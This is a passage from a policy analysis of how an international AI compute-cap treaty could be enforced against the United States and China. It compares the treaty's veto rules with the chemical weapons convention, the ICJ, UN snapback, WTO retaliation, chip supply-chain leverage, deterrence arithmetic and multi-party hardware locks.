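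The United States or China could also obstruct inspections by not paying for them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget that November, largely because the United States had not paid its dues in full. The agency's head told staff that operations would pause in December to take stock. Under the MIRI draft, only council members pay for the technical body. If the United States and China split the cost equally, either could cut the budget in half by not paying.

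### Protective Actions

If the council does nothing, Article XII lets any party act alone. A state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging computers over the internet, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would in principle be enough to justify these actions.

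The response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured response or treat it as a provocation. Scher and colleagues call this deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and argue that stating it openly makes the consequences clearer and misuse less likely.

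Kenya has the same formal right as China to sabotage a data centre in Virginia, but it couldn't do much damage, and few governments would stake their security on an American promise not to retaliate. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are also discouraging for weaker states. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. North Korea, which had tested a nuclear weapon, received sanctions. None of these cases involved force against a great power.

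The United States could block an inspection that might have made a Chinese attack unnecessary. The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but China could then block a finding that its attack had been excessive. The vetoes therefore make unilateral force more likely in a serious dispute, although the complaint procedure is meant to prevent it.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments deny that self-defence covers a threat that may be years away. The parties could accept a broader reading among themselves, but the Charter takes priority over other treaties.

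### Nine votes to keep an inspection alive

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, has the opposite voting rule. Any member may request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's executive council stops it. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the council 12 hours to do this, and allows it only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

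The council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both had seats, 39 members could vote, and any nine of them could keep the inspection going by not voting to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, a single refusal ends the inspection. The inspectors' final report also goes to every member of the convention, whereas inspectors under the draft report to the Executive Council.

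Scher and colleagues could not adopt this rule without changing the council. If the United States stood aside on a council of two, China alone would decide whether to inspect American sites, up to the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year. Neither government would accept giving the other that power. A council with a dozen other members could let the accused country stand aside without giving its rival sole control.

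The chemical weapons rule remains untested in practice. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, as the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes.

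Members may hold back from accusing one another because they may have to reveal how they know about a site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim victory. The accused might also request an inspection in return. Members have instead asked the OPCW for less confrontational missions, including several in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Some have neglected to prepare for a challenge inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country.

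Equal rules have still had consequences for one great power, Russia. In November 2023, OPCW members voted it off their elected council. The following May, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers, which Russia denied. Losing the seat embarrassed Russia, but there is no sign that it changed Russian conduct.

### When a court rules against a great power

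An agreement could send disputes to a court, where neither the United States nor China would have a veto. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice ruled in June 1986 that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and by arming and training the contra rebels. The court ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation.

The United States had walked out in January 1985, after the court ruled that it could hear the case, and later that year withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, without effect. Congress gave the contras another $100 million in 1986. A new Nicaraguan government dropped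 the compensation claim in 1991. The judgment may have helped American opponents of the policy, but military aid ended only after they won a vote in the House of Representatives in 1988.

China has behaved similarly. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected many of its claims in the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines. China had refused to take part, and it declared the ruling void.

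The Nicaragua judgment also weakens the case for Protective Actions. The court held that supplying weapons to another country's rebels was not an armed attack and so did not justify self-defence. It is hard to see how a training run could count as an armed attack.

### Penalties that need no vote

One way round a veto is to make the penalty automatic unless a council votes to prevent it. The Security Council did this in 2015, when it approved the nuclear deal with Iran. As UN News (2025) explains, any participant in the deal could report a significant breach. The council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and if the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned. Diplomats call this "snapback". It meant that Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to stop the old sanctions from returning, as they might have done to block new ones.

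Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September Russia objected that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for the process, but only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later the council rejected a Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the relief for six months, and the sanctions returned.

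Russia and China did not accept the result. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in September 2026, the day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, they opposed an American-backed effort to revive the committee that supervised the sanctions. On 17 September, eleven Council members voted to keep the experts who monitored the sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Snapback had overcome their vetoes once, but it couldn't stop them from blocking later decisions or make them apply the sanctions.

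A compute agreement could use the same method, with a penalty that the accused state doesn't control. The parties could agree in advance that a state loses the right to sell AI services in their countries if it refuses an inspection. The ban would begin after 30 days without a council decision, unless a majority voted against it. This could be expensive for American companies, which have large markets abroad. But the other countries would lose services that their hospitals and businesses depend on, and some would probably make exceptions.

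### What trade retaliation has achieved

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives some idea of how well market penalties work. If a country loses a case and keeps breaking the rules, the winner may restrict trade with it up to an amount set by arbitrators. Members can block this only if all of them, including the winner, agree.

Brazil used the system against the United States over cotton subsidies. In 2009 the arbitrators gave Brazil the right to retaliate, and the following year it prepared measures worth about $829 million, including threats to American patents. The United States agreed to pay a Brazilian cotton fund about $147 million a year, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to settle the case. It changed its subsidies only gradually, but Brazil got far more from the United States than Nicaragua did.

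Trade retaliation gets results faster when it comes from a larger market. In 2003 President Bush dropped tariffs on steel after the European Union threatened duties on about $2 billion of American goods, including Florida citrus. Antigua, with about 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling and the right to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions.

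Brazil has too few chips to answer a breach with a large training run, so it would have to retaliate in other areas, as it did with patents in the cotton dispute. But the $829 million in that dispute is less than a tenth of one percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in 2026. To deter a run that investors thought would decide the AI race, many countries would have to impose a far larger penalty together.

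The United States has also shown how to disable such a system. It blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A losing country can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its later steel tariffs. An automatic penalty is therefore safer if it doesn't depend on an institution whose appointments the accused can block.

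### Leaving in protest

An injured party can also withdraw, but under the MIRI draft it would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still face Protective Actions. If the United States broke the cap and blocked the finding of a violation, Brazil would lose its large clusters if it withdrew in protest.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may suspend its own duties if another's serious breach radically changes the position of every party. The drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. A compute agreement could include a similar rule, so that if an independent panel found a serious breach, the other parties could suspend their duties and keep their chips. They would then no longer be bound while a superpower cheated, though most would gain little in practice because they couldn't train a frontier model anyway.

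### What other suppliers could withhold

The United States relies on other countries to make advanced chips. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the main processor dies for AI chips, and those factories depend on equipment and materials from several countries.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | slows new factories, then wears down existing ones | limited to older machines, since China never received the most advanced |
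| Japan | light-sensitive chemicals, packaging film and coating machines | severe within months, but mostly through factories in Taiwan and South Korea | severe within months for Chinese factories |
| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory | leaves mainly Micron, the smallest of the three makers | small, since American rules already restrict sales |
| Taiwan | fabrication of advanced chips | stops most new AI chips | small, since Taiwan already refuses most of this work |
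| China | refined rare earths and magnets | affects chip equipment, cars and weapons | none |

Any one of these suppliers could do serious damage by itself, so they would need to act together mainly to share the retaliation. The Netherlands faced retaliation from China alone in 2025. On 30 September its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control.

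A coalition acting against the United States would also have trouble limiting its embargo to American companies. If Japan stopped selling chemicals to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, chips would run short everywhere, including in Japan. To cut off only American AI companies, Taiwan would have to refuse their orders, or South Korea would have to refuse to sell memory for their chips. Taiwan depends on American weapons and South Korea hosts American troops, so neither is likely to try this over a breach of a compute cap.

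Washington can also punish the suppliers through its rules on foreign products made with American technology. In May 2020 it tightened these rules against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders even though they had provided more than a tenth of its revenue. Under American law, Washington can forbid ASML to sell a machine to China, but it can't order ASML to sell one to Intel. It could cut off the American parts that ASML needs, including the light sources that an ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds for the company's most advanced machines. Neither side could then make new machines, but the United States would still have the ones already in its factories.

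The suppliers have already used much of their leverage against China. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, so it can't threaten to take them away. It could stop servicing older ones, and Japan could withhold chemicals, but China could respond by restricting rare earth exports. Leverage also weakens when a country uses it. After Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korean firms found other sources for some of them.

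An embargo would also take time to have an effect, because it wouldn't touch existing chips. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 58 days at 40 percent of their peak rate. If a tenth of them failed each year and Google could replace none, 59 percent would remain after five years (0.9⁵), and the same run would take 98 days. The suppliers could harm the United States if it stayed outside an agreement for a decade, but they couldn't stop a training run that had already begun.

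### Deterrence between the two powers

Only the United States and China can respond quickly to a breach by the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that the two already deter each other to some extent. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert damage to training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. The paper recommends that governments agree on this ladder of escalation in advance and build large data centres away from cities.

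Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher and forecaster, replied that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a government may not know how close a rival's laboratory is to a decisive advance. An attack might also delay the project only briefly, since the laboratory could keep copies of its model elsewhere. David Abecassis, a lead author of the MIRI draft, argued that the scheme needed earlier and clearer red lines. The scheme also differs from Cold War deterrence because a state would have to strike first, on a suspicion that could be wrong, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack.

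A compute cap with inspections would answer some of this, because it would replace a vague fear of dominance with a specific limit, and inspectors could often determine whether a state had exceeded it. A low cap would create a new problem, though, because severe threats over small breaches wouldn't be credible. China might plausibly threaten a cyberattack over an American training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, but it wouldn't risk war over one of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and American officials would know that. The two governments would therefore also need milder responses for small breaches.

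A threat deters cheating when p × r × L is greater than G, where p is the chance that the rival detects a breach, r is the chance that it then responds, L is what the cheat would lose from the response, and G is what the cheat would gain from the breach. If China would detect a large American violation 80 percent of the time and then respond half the time, the United States would have to lose more than 2.5 times what it gained (1 ÷ 0.4) for the threat to work. If Brazil would detect the violation 10 percent of the time and respond in a fifth of those cases, the loss would have to be more than 50 times the gain, and Brazil cannot threaten a loss that large.

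The United States and China could each deter the other from breaking a cap, but China's deterrent would be weaker. If the United States broke the cap, China's safest response would be to resume its own training. That would be a weak threat, because the United States has more chips and would probably win the race that followed. China would therefore have to do something more, such as cutting off rare earths or resorting to sabotage. The United States has more options against China, including tightening chip controls and speeding up its own training.

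### Whether anyone else is protected

When only one of the two powers cheats, other countries may benefit from its rival's response. Brazil, for example, doesn't have to persuade China to care about a secret American training run, because China will act for its own reasons. If the United States then stops, Brazil is safer too.

Brazil has no such protection if both powers want to exceed the cap. In the formula above, r then falls to zero for each of them, however good the inspections are. Neither power would have much reason to act on a breach that harmed only a weaker country, such as an American inspector passing a Brazilian company's training methods to a competitor. But a breach by Brazil would worry both powers, and they could punish it together. Enforcement would therefore be unequal even if every country had the same duties.

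Other countries would also share the harm from deterrence without any say in its use. If China disabled a data centre in Virginia, a hospital in Nairobi that rented a model hosted there might lose access to the model the same day.

Other countries would need a penalty that neither the United States nor China could veto to have comparable protection. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would disable chips unless several parties regularly approved their use. Suppose a new chip ran only if three of five keyholders renewed its licence every month, and the keyholders were the United States, China, Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States alone could not shut down China's chips, and the two powers together could not keep their own running if the other three refused. Brazil would then share control of a real penalty against either power.

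Such locks would not affect chips already in use, and a government with physical control of its chips might learn to break them. A hacker or hostile keyholder might use them to shut down services that people needed. The United States and China would have strong reasons to refuse the locks, particularly on military computers. If either country refused an inspection, other countries could close their markets to its AI services. This penalty would be slower and weaker than the locks, but it would not require new hardware or anyone's permission.
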